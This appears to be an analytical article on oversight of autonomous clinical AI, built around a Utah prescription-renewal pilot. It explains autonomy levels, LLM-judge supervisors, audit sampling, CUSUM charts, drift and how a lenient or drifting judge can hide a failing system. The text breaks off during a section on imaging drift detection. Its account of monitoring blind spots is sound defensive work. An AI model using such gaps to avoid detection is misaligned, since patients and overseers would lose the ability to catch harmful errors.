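# Monitoring and AI Supervision as Conditions for Autonomous Clinical AI

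## What it means for an AI to be the primary clinical decision-maker

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that takes part in diagnosing patients, prescribing for them or managing their treatment. Most of it works under supervision. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* observes that people still oversee most of what happens even with newer systems that can carry out several steps of care in a row. Some developers, regulators and physicians now propose to drop the clinician's approval for certain tasks and rely instead on continuous monitoring, done partly by other AI models. An AI working this way would be the primary clinical decision-maker, meaning that its decisions would take effect without anyone else first approving the individual case. Whether this is wise depends largely on whether the monitoring would detect harmful errors and lead to action soon enough to replace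 a clinician's review of each case.

### One prescription under three arrangements

Suppose a 68-year-old man who has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for six years runs out of refills. A renewal generally requires a licensed prescriber's authorisation (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*), but he opens a web application instead of booking an appointment. Utah is testing such software with a company named Doctronic, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps. The patient proves his identity and photographs his pill bottle. The software compares the label with the records of Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions, then asks why he takes the drug, whether it works, what side effects he has noticed, what else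 he takes and whether his blood tests are up to date. If his answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, the case goes to a physician.

Suppose one answer is wrong. Lisinopril can raise the level of potassium in the blood, and too much potassium can disturb the heartbeat, so prescribers order periodic blood tests. The man replies that his tests are up to date, and the software renews his prescription. But his last test measured only cholesterol, and he has since started using a potassium-based salt substitute, which he does not think of as a medicine.

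Under per-case review (often called "human in the loop"), a clinician reads this renewal before the pharmacy receives it. Utah's agreement requires this review for the first 250 patients, and in early November 2026 Tanner reported that the pilot was still in this phase. A clinician who opens the man's laboratory record will see the gap and hold the prescription, but one who reads only the software's account of the conversation will probably approve it, because the account repeats the patient's mistake.

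With a human on the loop, the software sends the renewal by itself while people monitor the whole system and take over selected cases. Under the agreement, physicians read every decision after the fact for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% of renewals each month. At that later rate, there is at least a 90% chance that no physician reads this man's renewal in the routine sample. If one does, he may already have finished a 30-day supply. A second AI model also reviews every conversation, and the pharmacist can see that an AI issued the prescription and can refer it to a physician. David Nau, a professor of pharmacy quoted in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), points out that a pharmacist can also take the man's blood pressure, which the software cannot. Neither the second model nor the pharmacist would discover the potassium unless something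 prompted somebody to ask about it.

Without human monitoring, nobody checks a sample of the AI's decisions. The error is discovered if the man falls ill and a doctor connects the illness with the renewal, but even then the developer may never hear of it.

The name on the prescription is a poor guide to who decided. Nau notes that in the later phases a Doctronic physician will still appear as the prescriber, although the AI will make the decision independently. A clinician's signature in the early phase could be nearly as empty, if the clinician has ten seconds for each case. Utah's draft bill of November 2026 tries to close that gap. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient,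 with authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

- reading only some of the outputs
- looking at an output once the patient already has it
- verifying no more than that the software worked or that somebody filled in the paperwork
- a veto arrangement, in which a clinician's silence lets the output through
- review by a clinician whose workload, time or information does not allow a proper judgement of the case

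By that test, Utah's agreement provides for autonomy with monitoring after the first 250 patients. Review by a clinician who sees only the software's account arguably fails the test too.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" predate current systems. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) included both as forms of oversight and added that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs. The terms remain loosely defined. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* describes "human in the loop" as "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and divides it into four loops: design, clinical use, governance (who approves which tool) and learning (who tracks performance and updates after deployment). Per-case review belongs to the clinical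 loop and monitoring to the learning loop. A proposal to put humans "on the loop" therefore removes them from the clinical loop and relies much more heavily on the learning loop.

### The step from A2 to A3

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, proposes a five-level scale of clinical autonomy. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the lisinopril renewal.

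| Level | Name | The renewal at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software explains what lisinopril does and which blood tests go with it |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The software recommends renewal; the clinician writes the prescription |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software prepares a prescription ready to send; it goes out once a clinician approves it |
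| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software sends the prescription itself, within fixed limits on drugs and number of renewals |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software manages the man's blood pressure over months and changes dose or drug as readings come in |

A level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a product. The same program could be at A3 for renewing lisinopril and at A1 for changing its dose. The level depends mainly on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person must authorise each case.

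Liu and Liu mark two boundaries. At the first, between A1 and A2, the software begins to prepare actions that a system can execute, though each still needs explicit and informed approval before release. They call the second, between A2 and A3, the delegation boundary, because beyond it the action goes ahead without anyone authorising that case at the time. Utah crosses the delegation boundary after its first 250 patients.

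The step from A2 to A3 is the one at issue because it changes how errors reach the patient. Up to A2, a bad renewal reaches the patient only if the software errs and the clinician then misses the error. At A3 the clinician's check comes later or not at all, so the harm depends on how long an error lasts before someone notices. The step from A3 to A4 matters too, since a system that adjusts treatment over months can build one error on another, but the clinician's approval is already gone at A3. Other classifications draw the line in much the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* leaves approval with the clinician at its advisory level and rules out independent execution there. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad review, likewise treats drafting an order for approval and placing the order as different levels of agency.

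The scale does not imply that systems should move to higher levels. Liu and Liu say that some tasks may stay at A1 or A2 permanently, and they want developers to justify any higher level with an "autonomy safety case", a structured argument that ties the system's authority to evidence from the actual setting. They also say that their worked examples show how to classify a system and are not evidence that it is reliable.

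### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. Chatbots run on LLMs. A clinical agent is an AI system that takes actions in patient care as well as producing text or scores. Doctronic's software becomes a clinical agent once it can send a prescription.

An AI supervisor is a model or software layer that checks a clinical AI's outputs or actions and can flag, block or escalate them. Developers call the supervisor an LLM judge when it is an LLM that grades the output against written criteria, and Utah's agreement includes one. The judge reads the same conversation the first model conducted, so if the man never mentions his salt substitute, both models lack that important fact. AMIA asks that humans, not only a second AI, review a system's explanations and documentation.

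Sensitivity and specificity measure how good any checker is, human or machine. Sensitivity is the share of real errors it catches, and specificity is the share of correct outputs it lets pass. Suppose 1,000 renewals include 20 wrong ones. A supervisor with 90% sensitivity catches 18 and misses 2. If its specificity is 95%, it also stops 49 of the 980 correct renewals. Physicians then receive 67 flagged cases, of which only about a quarter are real errors, so safety depends partly on their patience with false alarms.

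Counting errors requires a reference standard, the best available answer to compare a decision with. For the renewal, it might be a potassium test two weeks later or the joint judgment of two physicians who have read the full record. One of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's benchmarks is how often the reviewing physician agrees with the AI, which is easier to measure but weaker evidence. A physician who relies on the patient's word, as the software did, will agree with the AI, and the renewal will be recorded as a success even if it was an error.

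Drift is a change over time in patients, data, the model or its use that can alter performance. For example, a pharmacy chain might redesign its labels, causing the software to misread doses, or the developer might install a newer LLM that accepts vaguer answers about blood tests.

Escalation means handing a case from the AI to a clinician because of risk, uncertainty or a rule. In Utah's agreement, the triggers include conflicting information and signs of a complication from the drug, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* suggests a longer list of reasons for closer review, including severe or irreversible harm, time pressure and concerns about equity. Some designs are based mainly on dividing cases between the AI and clinicians. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues,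 2025) proposes letting an AI act alone on cases that meet set criteria and support clinicians on the rest.

### The argument for autonomy under monitoring

Advocates rarely set out their case step by step. Put as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Testing before release cannot reveal every failure.
2. Clinicians cannot review every case at scale, and their review may not improve the decisions.
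3. Monitoring after release can find the failures that testing missed.
4. People or software can stop those failures before they do much harm.
5. So a health system may let an AI act alone, on condition that someone monitors it.

The claim about testing is the least controversial, and simple arithmetic supports much of it. If physicians checked 250 renewals and found no harmful errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (at that rate, a sample of 250 would contain no harmful errors about 5% of the time). Drift also adds failures that did not exist when the system was tested. Relevant evidence would come from comparing the same system before and after release, or in different hospitals. This premise is as much a reason to keep the clinician as it is to monitor the system.

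Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the Utah agreement, reports that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) replies that every renewal requires reassessing the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Both may be right, since the board describes the purpose of review and the company describes what often happens.

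The other claim concerns accuracy, and only studies that compare clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together can settle it. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a case that is hard to review, in which an AI flags a thyroid nodule as suspicious but the doctor at the bedside thinks it is a harmless cyst. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, while overriding it takes extra work and exposes the doctor to liability if the AI was right. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that, on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform humans who use the same AI, but acknowledges that such tasks do not capture the breadth of practice.

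Whether monitoring finds failures is partly a statistical question of how many cases are needed to distinguish a real change from chance. Tests on hospital data show whether the methods work on messy records. Surveys show whether hospitals use them, which matters because a method that does well in theory protects nobody if the hospital doesn't run it. The obvious way to test an AI supervisor is to plant known errors and count how many it catches.

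Finding a failure is different from stopping it in time. A second paper by Liu and Liu, *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026), defines recoverability by whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences stay within bounds. The paper concerns machines that move patients or instruments, but its criteria fit a prescription reasonably well. A blood test can detect high potassium. The pharmacy can hold the tablets until the man collects them, and a 30-day supply limits his exposure more than a 90-day one. Stopping the drug usually helps, but not if his heart has already stopped. Some designs automate the response. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical software, includes a "circuit breaker" that lowers a system's autonomy when monitored measures cross a threshold. The relevant evidence is how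 long it takes to get from the first bad decision to the alarm, and from the alarm to an actual change.

Besides the four premises, the conclusion requires a judgement about how much residual harm is acceptable and who is responsible for it, which monitoring cannot supply. Experience can add evidence from devices that already decide alone and from trials like Utah's. Advocates appeal to precedent, as in the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill that compares clinical AI with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who entered medicine through supervised practice. The comparison has some force, but an AI, unlike a nurse practitioner, can change overnight and can have the same blind spot in every clinic in the state at once. More cautious proposals allow for these differences. *ClinGuard* would grant autonomy separately for each type of task, version of the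 care pathway and hospital unit, so success in one setting would not automatically extend autonomy to another. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) would widen an AI's authority only as evidence accumulates.

Supervision may also leave the AI with little autonomy. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) argues that a prescribing system looks more like heavily supervised decision support than an autonomous agent if it abstains when its confidence is low, brings in clinicians according to the type of uncertainty, and exposes its reasoning for audit. That seems right for a system that escalates half its cases, but it is less convincing for one that escalates 3%, because no clinician approves the decision in the other 97%.

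### Learning of a problem after it has happened

In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026), an opinion article in the health news outlet STAT, epidemiologist Katherine Goodman and physician Daniel Morgan, both at the University of Maryland, challenge the premises about finding and stopping failures. They think a doctor "on the loop" is like a school principal, who learns of trouble when a student turns up at the office, rather than a factory manager who can see the whole floor, as the phrase suggests. The arrangement depends on the AI to identify difficult cases and refer them to a doctor, and they argue that AI is much worse at recognising when it needs help than at passing medical exams.

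In the lisinopril case, nothing in the conversation looks unusual, so no trigger fires and no physician reviews it. Random sampling partly avoids this problem because it picks cases regardless of the AI's confidence, but it is slow to detect errors. If physicians read 10% of renewals, a recurring fault must affect 22 patients before there is a 90% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If they read 5%, it must affect 45. These figures assume that the physician recognises the error in any affected case they read, which here would require checking the laboratory record.

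Recalling a random sample of patients for a potassium test would do better, because it measures what happened to them rather than how the conversation read. Goodman and Morgan ask for similar work, including large trials that track patient outcomes and evaluations in real use that catch problems quickly. They add that the companies will hold much of the data, so outside researchers can do this work only if the companies choose to share it.

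## The statistics of monitoring a clinical AI after deployment

Goodman and Morgan fear that a doctor "on the loop" will learn of errors too late. A health system can calculate part of this delay before it switches the software on. To do so, it needs to know how often the AI fails now, how large a rise in failures would matter, how many decisions clinicians will check, and how many false alarms they will tolerate.

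### The monitoring cycle

For software like Utah's prescription-renewal system, monitoring goes through six steps:

1. Log every decision, with the information that went in, the output, and the version of the model that produced it.
2. Watch the incoming data for changes, such as older patients or redesigned pill labels.
3. Draw a random sample of decisions and have clinicians work out the right answer for each one (an audit).
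4. Test whether performance has fallen by more than chance would explain.
5. Find the cause.
6. Go back to an earlier version, or suspend the software.

The other monitoring steps depend on logging. A hospital that doesn't know which version of a model issued each renewal can't tell whether an update caused a series of bad ones. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record called MedLog, with nine fields for each use of a model: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs, intermediate material such as retrieved documents, the outputs, later outcomes, and feedback. The software opens the record when the model starts running, so there is an entry even if it crashes, and adds the outcome if one becomes available weeks later.

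One trial of MedLog took place in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern, where a model called BEACON warns of failing circulation or breathing. Clinicians had noticed many alarms just after admission. The log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, at about the same rate in patients who later deteriorated as in those who stayed stable, so the hospital stopped sending those alarms to physicians. The log also revealed a fault that nobody could have seen at the bedside. As the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, BEACON's predicted risk fell, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Missing tests made sick patients look safer, which is much the same problem as in the lisinopril renewal.

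### Why changed data and lost performance need separate tests

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the statistical work into two hypothesis tests, one for changes in patient data and one for changes in the AI's performance. A hypothesis test starts from an assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the observed data would be surprising if it were true. The null hypothesis of the first test is that patient data has the same distribution now as before release. The null hypothesis of the second is that the AI's performance score has fallen by no more than τ (tau), the largest drop the hospital will accept.

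Monitoring needs separate tests for changes in inputs and changes in performance, because inputs can change without causing harm. If a pharmacy chain brings in younger customers, the average age falls, but the renewals may be as good as before. With 100,000 records, a test for any difference will detect a shift of a few months in average age. The performance test flags such a shift only if it lowers performance by more than τ. The input test uses data that is available immediately at no extra cost, while the performance test also needs labels, which are answers from the reference standard.

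Performance can also fall while the inputs look the same. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, but a given input still calls for the same answer. The younger customers are an example.
- **Label shift:** the mix of right answers changes, as when influenza becomes more common in winter.
- **Concept drift:** the same input now calls for a different answer.

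Suppose potassium-based salt substitutes become popular. Patients' ages, doses and answers to the software stay the same, but a renewal that was safe last year is now riskier. No test on the logged inputs can detect this, because the software never asks about salt.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing performance after a test on the data finds a significant change. This order is reasonable in their scheme because their tests for concept drift use labels. It becomes dangerous if a hospital monitors only the inputs and waits for them to change before auditing anything, so random audits need to run continuously.

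### The rule of three

The previous calculation for Utah's pilot, that 250 clean cases are compatible with a true error rate as high as 1.2%, comes from a general rule. Let *p* be the true rate of harmful errors, and suppose that cases are independent. The chance that one case is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

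(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If Utah's physicians also found no errors among the next 1,000 patients, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to 3/1,250, or 0.24%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error. That standard is reasonable, since a service that renews a million prescriptions a year would still harm 100 people a year at that rate. But a service that audits ten renewals a day would need more than eight years to meet it. The developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then, and strictly speaking, each replacement restarts the count.

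Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant experienced. The rule also works for subgroups (*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*). If 30 of the 250 patients had kidney disease, the upper limit for them is about 10%.

Finding one error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.9% for 250 cases. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful error they see. If they recognise only half, the limit when they find no errors doubles from 1.2% to 2.4%. If they can't see a type of error, as with the missing potassium test, even 30,000 reviews with no errors found would put no upper limit on how often it happens.

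### A chart for a failure rate that doubles

The rule of three suits a decision about release, but it is poor for monitoring a system over time because it gives cases from last January the same weight as yesterday's. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running score instead. CUSUM charts began in manufacturing, and surgeons now use them to follow their own results. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) studied them for hospitals in Bavaria, where the existing annual review can delay intervention until a year and a half after a bad event.

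Suppose that 2% of renewals fail under normal conditions, and that the hospital wants to know if the rate rises to 4%. After each audited case, the score changes by the logarithm of how much likelier the result is at 4% than at 2%:

- a failure adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693
- a success subtracts 0.0206, because ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206

The score cannot go below zero, and the alarm goes off at 4. Starting from zero, it would take six failures in a row to trigger the alarm. About 34 successes cancel one failure. *Debate*, an article comparing ways of monitoring surgeons, explains that without the floor at zero, a long run of good results could hide a new decline.

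While the true rate stays at 2%, the score changes on average by 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0206 = −0.0063 per case, so it keeps falling back to zero. At 4% the average change is 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = +0.0079. Climbing to 4 at that pace takes 4/0.0079, or roughly 500 audited cases. (The floor brings the true average closer to 400, but individual runs vary so much that 500 is a sensible figure for planning.)

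Those are audited cases, and most decisions are not audited. The table shows what happens before the alarm for a service that makes 50 decisions a day.

| Share of decisions audited | Decisions before the alarm | Failures among them | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 20 | 10 |
| One in ten | 5,000 | 200 | 100 |
| One in twenty | 10,000 | 400 | 200 |

The lower two rows match the audit rates that Utah plans for its later phase. When clinicians audit one decision in ten, they see 20 of the 200 failures. About 100 of the 200 would have happened at the old rate, and the other 100 are extra failures that accumulate before the alarm. A busier service reaches the alarm in fewer days, but after just as many failures.

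A jump in the failure rate to 20% would be much easier to detect than a doubling, and the same chart would alarm after about 33 audited cases.

A similar chart for fatal errors would react far too late. Suppose the hospital wants to detect a rise from 1 fatal error in 10,000 cases to 2 in 10,000. The alarm would now take about 100,000 audited cases. By then there would have been about 20 fatal errors in the audit and 200 altogether, nearly the same as the number of late refills before an alarm, because detecting a doubling takes roughly the same number of bad events whatever the starting rate. A hospital might tolerate 200 late refills, but not 200 deaths. It would have to investigate every one of the gravest errors and limit what the software may do from the start.

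### False alarms and small groups of patients

With the alarm threshold at 4 and a steady failure rate of 2%, this chart gives a false alarm about once in every 10,000 audited cases. Lowering the threshold to 3 would shorten the time to detect a real doubling of that rate by roughly a quarter, but make false alarms about three times as frequent. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe this as a balance between two average run lengths, one that should be long while all is well and one that should be short once something is wrong. Hubig and colleagues set the threshold by simulation. They generate 100,000 sequences at the acceptable failure rate, record the highest score in each, and choose a level that only a small fixed share of the sequences exceeds. With either method, an alarm is a reason to look for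 a cause but doesn't prove that there is one.

Many monitoring teams take a statistical test designed for one look at the data and repeat it each time a new result comes in. Every look adds another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tried this procedure on streams of graded AI answers in which nothing had changed, and it raised an alarm on 75% of them. Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever grows tenfold is at most 10%. A team that raises an alarm only after a tenfold gain can therefore look as often as it likes and still keep the risk of a false alarm to 10%.

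A chart that pools all patients can miss a rise in failures within a small group. Suppose 5% of patients have kidney disease and their failure rate rises from 2% to 10%, while everyone else's stays at 2%. The overall rate is then 2.4%. But the chart's score tends to rise only when the true rate is above about 2.9%, so the chart will probably never detect the change. Li found the same effect in an experiment. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild loss of quality in one topic at any of the three sampling rates tried, while separate monitors for each topic did.

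A separate chart for kidney patients would raise an alarm after about 80 audited kidney cases. If one decision in ten is audited, the AI will have handled about 800 kidney patients by then, with 80 failures. Auditing half of that group's renewals would reduce this to 160 patients and 16 failures, so heavier auditing of vulnerable groups is worth the effort.

The hospital can't keep adding charts without getting more false alarms, though. If it has 20 overlapping charts, for groups such as age, kidney function, language and clinic, and every audited case is included in all of them, it will get a false alarm about once every 500 audited cases, which is as long as it takes to detect a genuine doubling. Raising every alarm level from 4 to about 7 would restore the original false-alarm rate, but detecting a doubling would then take nearly 900 cases.

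Small hospitals have the same difficulty with all their patients. Hubig and colleagues simulated hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 relevant patients a year. In most simulations of the smallest hospital, there was no alarm within the year even though care had deteriorated. A small clinic that uses a prescribing AI would have to pool its results with those of other clinics to learn anything useful from a chart.

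### Late outcomes, and treatment that changes them

All these figures assume that someone can mark an audited case right or wrong straight away. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) observes that, in practice, reliable labels are often late, expensive or missing. If the reference standard for a renewal is a potassium test 30 days afterwards, a service that makes 50 decisions a day will make another 1,500 before the result for the deciding case comes back. At a 4% failure rate, that adds 60 failures to the 200.

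A hospital can use a substitute label that arrives sooner. The review describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, so that software can compare them with an imaging AI's predictions. Administrators then look into the mismatches. This saves time, but the language model also makes mistakes, so someone has to check it too.

Waiting doesn't help when treatment changes the outcome. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, use the example of TREWS, software that warns of septic shock, a dangerous collapse in blood pressure caused by infection. When TREWS gives a warning, clinicians order antibiotics sooner. If the antibiotics work, the patient never goes into shock and the warning counts as a false alarm in a simple tally, so the software appears less accurate the more often its warnings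 lead to successful treatment.

One answer is to evaluate the software only on untreated patients, whose outcomes the warning didn't affect, but it rated most of these patients low-risk. Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and nearly nobody below it. When the software's predictions went wrong mainly for the highest-risk patients, detection took much longer because the monitored group included very few of them.

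Feng and colleagues propose checking whether, among untreated patients with the same predicted risk, the event still happens as often as it used to. This comparison is valid if, at a given predicted risk, the choice to treat doesn't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. It is also valid if the choice depends on something hidden, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time. A hospital can't fully verify either condition from its own data.

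Some of the same researchers later compared six monitoring procedures and a simple uncorrected count in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023). They simulated software that predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Clinicians book follow-up visits for high-risk patients, and the visits prevent some readmissions, which makes the software's predictions look less accurate than they are. The uncorrected count was the fastest at detecting a change that affected all patients, but could be among the slowest at detecting other changes. Several of the corrected procedures give extra weight to patients with a rare combination of risk and treatment. If only one in ten high-risk patients goes without a follow-up visit, that patient counts as ten. This method needs at least a few such patients,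 and Feng and colleagues note that there are more likely to be none when the software is more accurate.

### When no clinician decides independently

When a clinician reviews every case, their decisions can also be used to monitor the AI. These decisions are available immediately, although they aren't fully independent because the clinician has usually seen the AI's proposal. If clinicians normally reject 3% of renewals and suddenly start to reject 8%, a CUSUM chart of their rejections would raise an alarm after about 135 cases, which is less than three days' work for a service making 50 decisions a day. Once the AI decides alone, this signal disappears, along with the protection that per-case review provided.

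The statistical corrections also work less well, because they depend on similar patients sometimes receiving different treatment. If an AI applies a fixed rule and nobody can overrule it, patients with the same recorded details always receive the same treatment. The data then contain no cases showing the outcome of the other choice, and weighting cannot supply them. The simulated clinicians in Feng and colleagues' study trusted the software too much but still made a few exceptions. Under full autonomy, the only exceptions are the cases the AI hands over, which are the unusual ones.

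Audits can restore part of the comparison. The auditor should decide what to do before seeing what the AI did. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends such blinding for clinicians who audit an LLM judge, and the same reason applies to auditing an AI that prescribes. An audit still can't show how the patient would have fared under the clinician's decision.

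In a randomised comparison, the service randomly assigns some patients to clinicians who decide without the AI, and compares their outcomes with those of patients whose care involves the AI. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing failure rates of 2% and 4%, it needs about 1,140 patients in each group. According to the review of machine-learning practice, ethical, regulatory, clinical and operational considerations can restrict the use of such comparison groups. For lisinopril renewals, the ethical objection seems weak, since the comparison group receives ordinary care. It is stronger where the alternative to the AI is a wait of several weeks, or where earlier trials have shown that the AI does better.

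### Monitoring language models by capability

Most of these methods assume a model with one task, such as predicting readmission, trained on data from a known set of patients. Dolin and colleagues exclude language models from their framework for now. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that this assumption does not hold for LLMs. A model that predicts sepsis gets worse as patients differ more from those in its training data. An LLM never had a defined training population for any clinical task, so there is no clear baseline for measuring such a difference. Its behaviour can still vary between groups of patients, or after a change in its instructions, in ways that are hard to predict.

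An LLM also does many tasks, and a hospital may have hundreds of uses to monitor. Kellogg and colleagues suggest monitoring the abilities that the tasks share, including summarising, extracting information, translating and clinical reasoning. They imagine a hospital that uses one LLM to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from conversations and write discharge instructions. Each task produces a few reports of missing information, too few to draw conclusions from. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and one fix corrects the problem in all three tasks.

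Pooling tasks gives the CUSUM chart more cases to work with. If each task contributes 170 audited cases, none comes close to the 500 needed to detect a doubling, but together they reach it. However, pooling can also hide a fault by diluting it, as happened with the kidney patients. A fault that affects only discharge instructions may get lost among good summaries, so pooled monitoring works best for faults that come from the shared model.

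For routine work, Kellogg and colleagues recommend that LLM judges and other automatic measures screen outputs frequently and that people review the flagged ones. They make an exception for models that recommend treatment with no human in the loop, which should be overseen individually and tested clinically before use. Capability-based monitoring could give the operators of a prescribing AI early warning of a weakness that appeared elsewhere in the hospital, but its proponents say it can't replace monitoring of the prescriptions.

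### Telling drift in the system from drift in its judge

When an LLM judge does the scoring, scores may fall because the clinical AI has become worse or because the judge has become stricter. The judge's developer can update the underlying model without telling anyone, and small changes to the judge can have large effects. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial systems that write clinical notes, in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

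Li's solution is a set of anchors, old answers that people have already graded. The current judge regrades one at regular intervals. The answers and human grades never change, so if the judge's grades drift away from the human ones, the judge must have changed. When the main monitor raises an alarm, the team waits for a set number of further items (the guard window). If the anchors have also triggered an alarm by the end of the window, the team blames the judge. Otherwise, it blames the system.

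Li tested this on general chatbot answers and summaries, none of them clinical. In one experiment, a newer version of the judge graded most aspects more generously, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one regraded for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 items or more. With only 50 anchors and one regraded for every 20 items, the method detected the change in 7% of runs. In another experiment, Li told the judge to be stricter. With a guard window of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. Too few anchors can mislead, because the main monitor then raises an alarm before the anchors reveal the change in the judge. In one such test on chatbot answers, the method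 wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

A judge that becomes more lenient is more dangerous for patients than one that becomes stricter. Its scores go up, so the main monitor raises no alarm even when the clinical AI fails. Only the anchors or clinicians would reveal the problem.

Anchors have limits too. Medical guidelines change, and an old human grade may no longer be right. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that fixed cases can't show whether the judge is still reliable for today's patients. They would combine them with clinicians' reviews of fresh cases, including a random sample of those the judge passed, and chart how often clinicians and judge disagree. The combination narrows down the cause:

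| Judge's grades on fixed cases | Judge's scores on new cases | Failures clinicians find in random audits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | Falling | Steady | The judge has drifted |
| Steady | Falling | Rising | The system has become worse, or the cases harder |
| Steady | Steady | Rising | The system is making errors that the judge's criteria don't cover |
| More lenient | Steady | Rising | The system has become worse and the judge's leniency hides it |

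Each row depends on the clinicians' audits. If AI models monitored each other without those audits, there would be no way to distinguish a stricter judge from a failing system, or to notice errors that the judge's criteria don't cover. How many errors LLM judges catch is a separate question that only experiments can answer.

### Rolling back or suspending

The right response depends on the cause. If an update to the clinical AI caused the failures, the developer can restore the previous version, provided the log identifies it and the developer still has it. If patients have changed, say because many now use salt substitutes, the previous version will make the same mistakes, and the hospital has to narrow the software's authority, add a question to the conversation or suspend renewals. If only the judge has drifted, suspending the clinical AI would needlessly deprive patients of care.

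Abou Mrad and colleagues want developers to set the criteria for a rollback in advance, and to reverse a change when clinical performance falls short even if the judge's scores are improving. They also warn that switching off a faulty judge may remove a safeguard if that judge blocks unsafe outputs or sends urgent cases to clinicians. The hospital should therefore test the fallback before release.

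When a clinical AI is taken offline, clinicians often have to do its work. If each case takes five minutes, a service that handles 1,000 renewals a day would need about 83 hours of clinicians' time daily, or ten clinicians working full days. A region that adopted the AI because it lacked prescribers is unlikely to have ten to spare, and those it does have may be out of practice. In an earlier version of their article, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) warned that reliance on LLMs can erode health workers' skills until a hospital finds it difficult to take a failing model offline. They proposed that professionals regularly do important tasks without AI.

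## Monitoring in practice, from tests on hospital data and surveys

The calculations above assume a known failure rate, a clear-cut change and a clinician who marks each audited case promptly. Hospital records are messier. Researchers have tested monitors on real clinical data, most often X-rays and scans, and separate surveys have measured how many hospitals run any monitor.

### An accuracy score that stayed level through COVID-19

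COVID-19 gave researchers a natural test of monitoring. Within a few weeks, hospital chest X-rays included many patients with a disease that no existing AI had been trained to recognise. Kore and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested whether a monitor would detect this change from the images alone, before anyone had labelled them.

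Kore and colleagues compared three drift detectors. The first used a neural network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, then compared recent lists with older ones. The second compared the outputs of a classifier that looks for common findings on chest X-rays, and the third combined the two. They also created artificial drift by altering the data.

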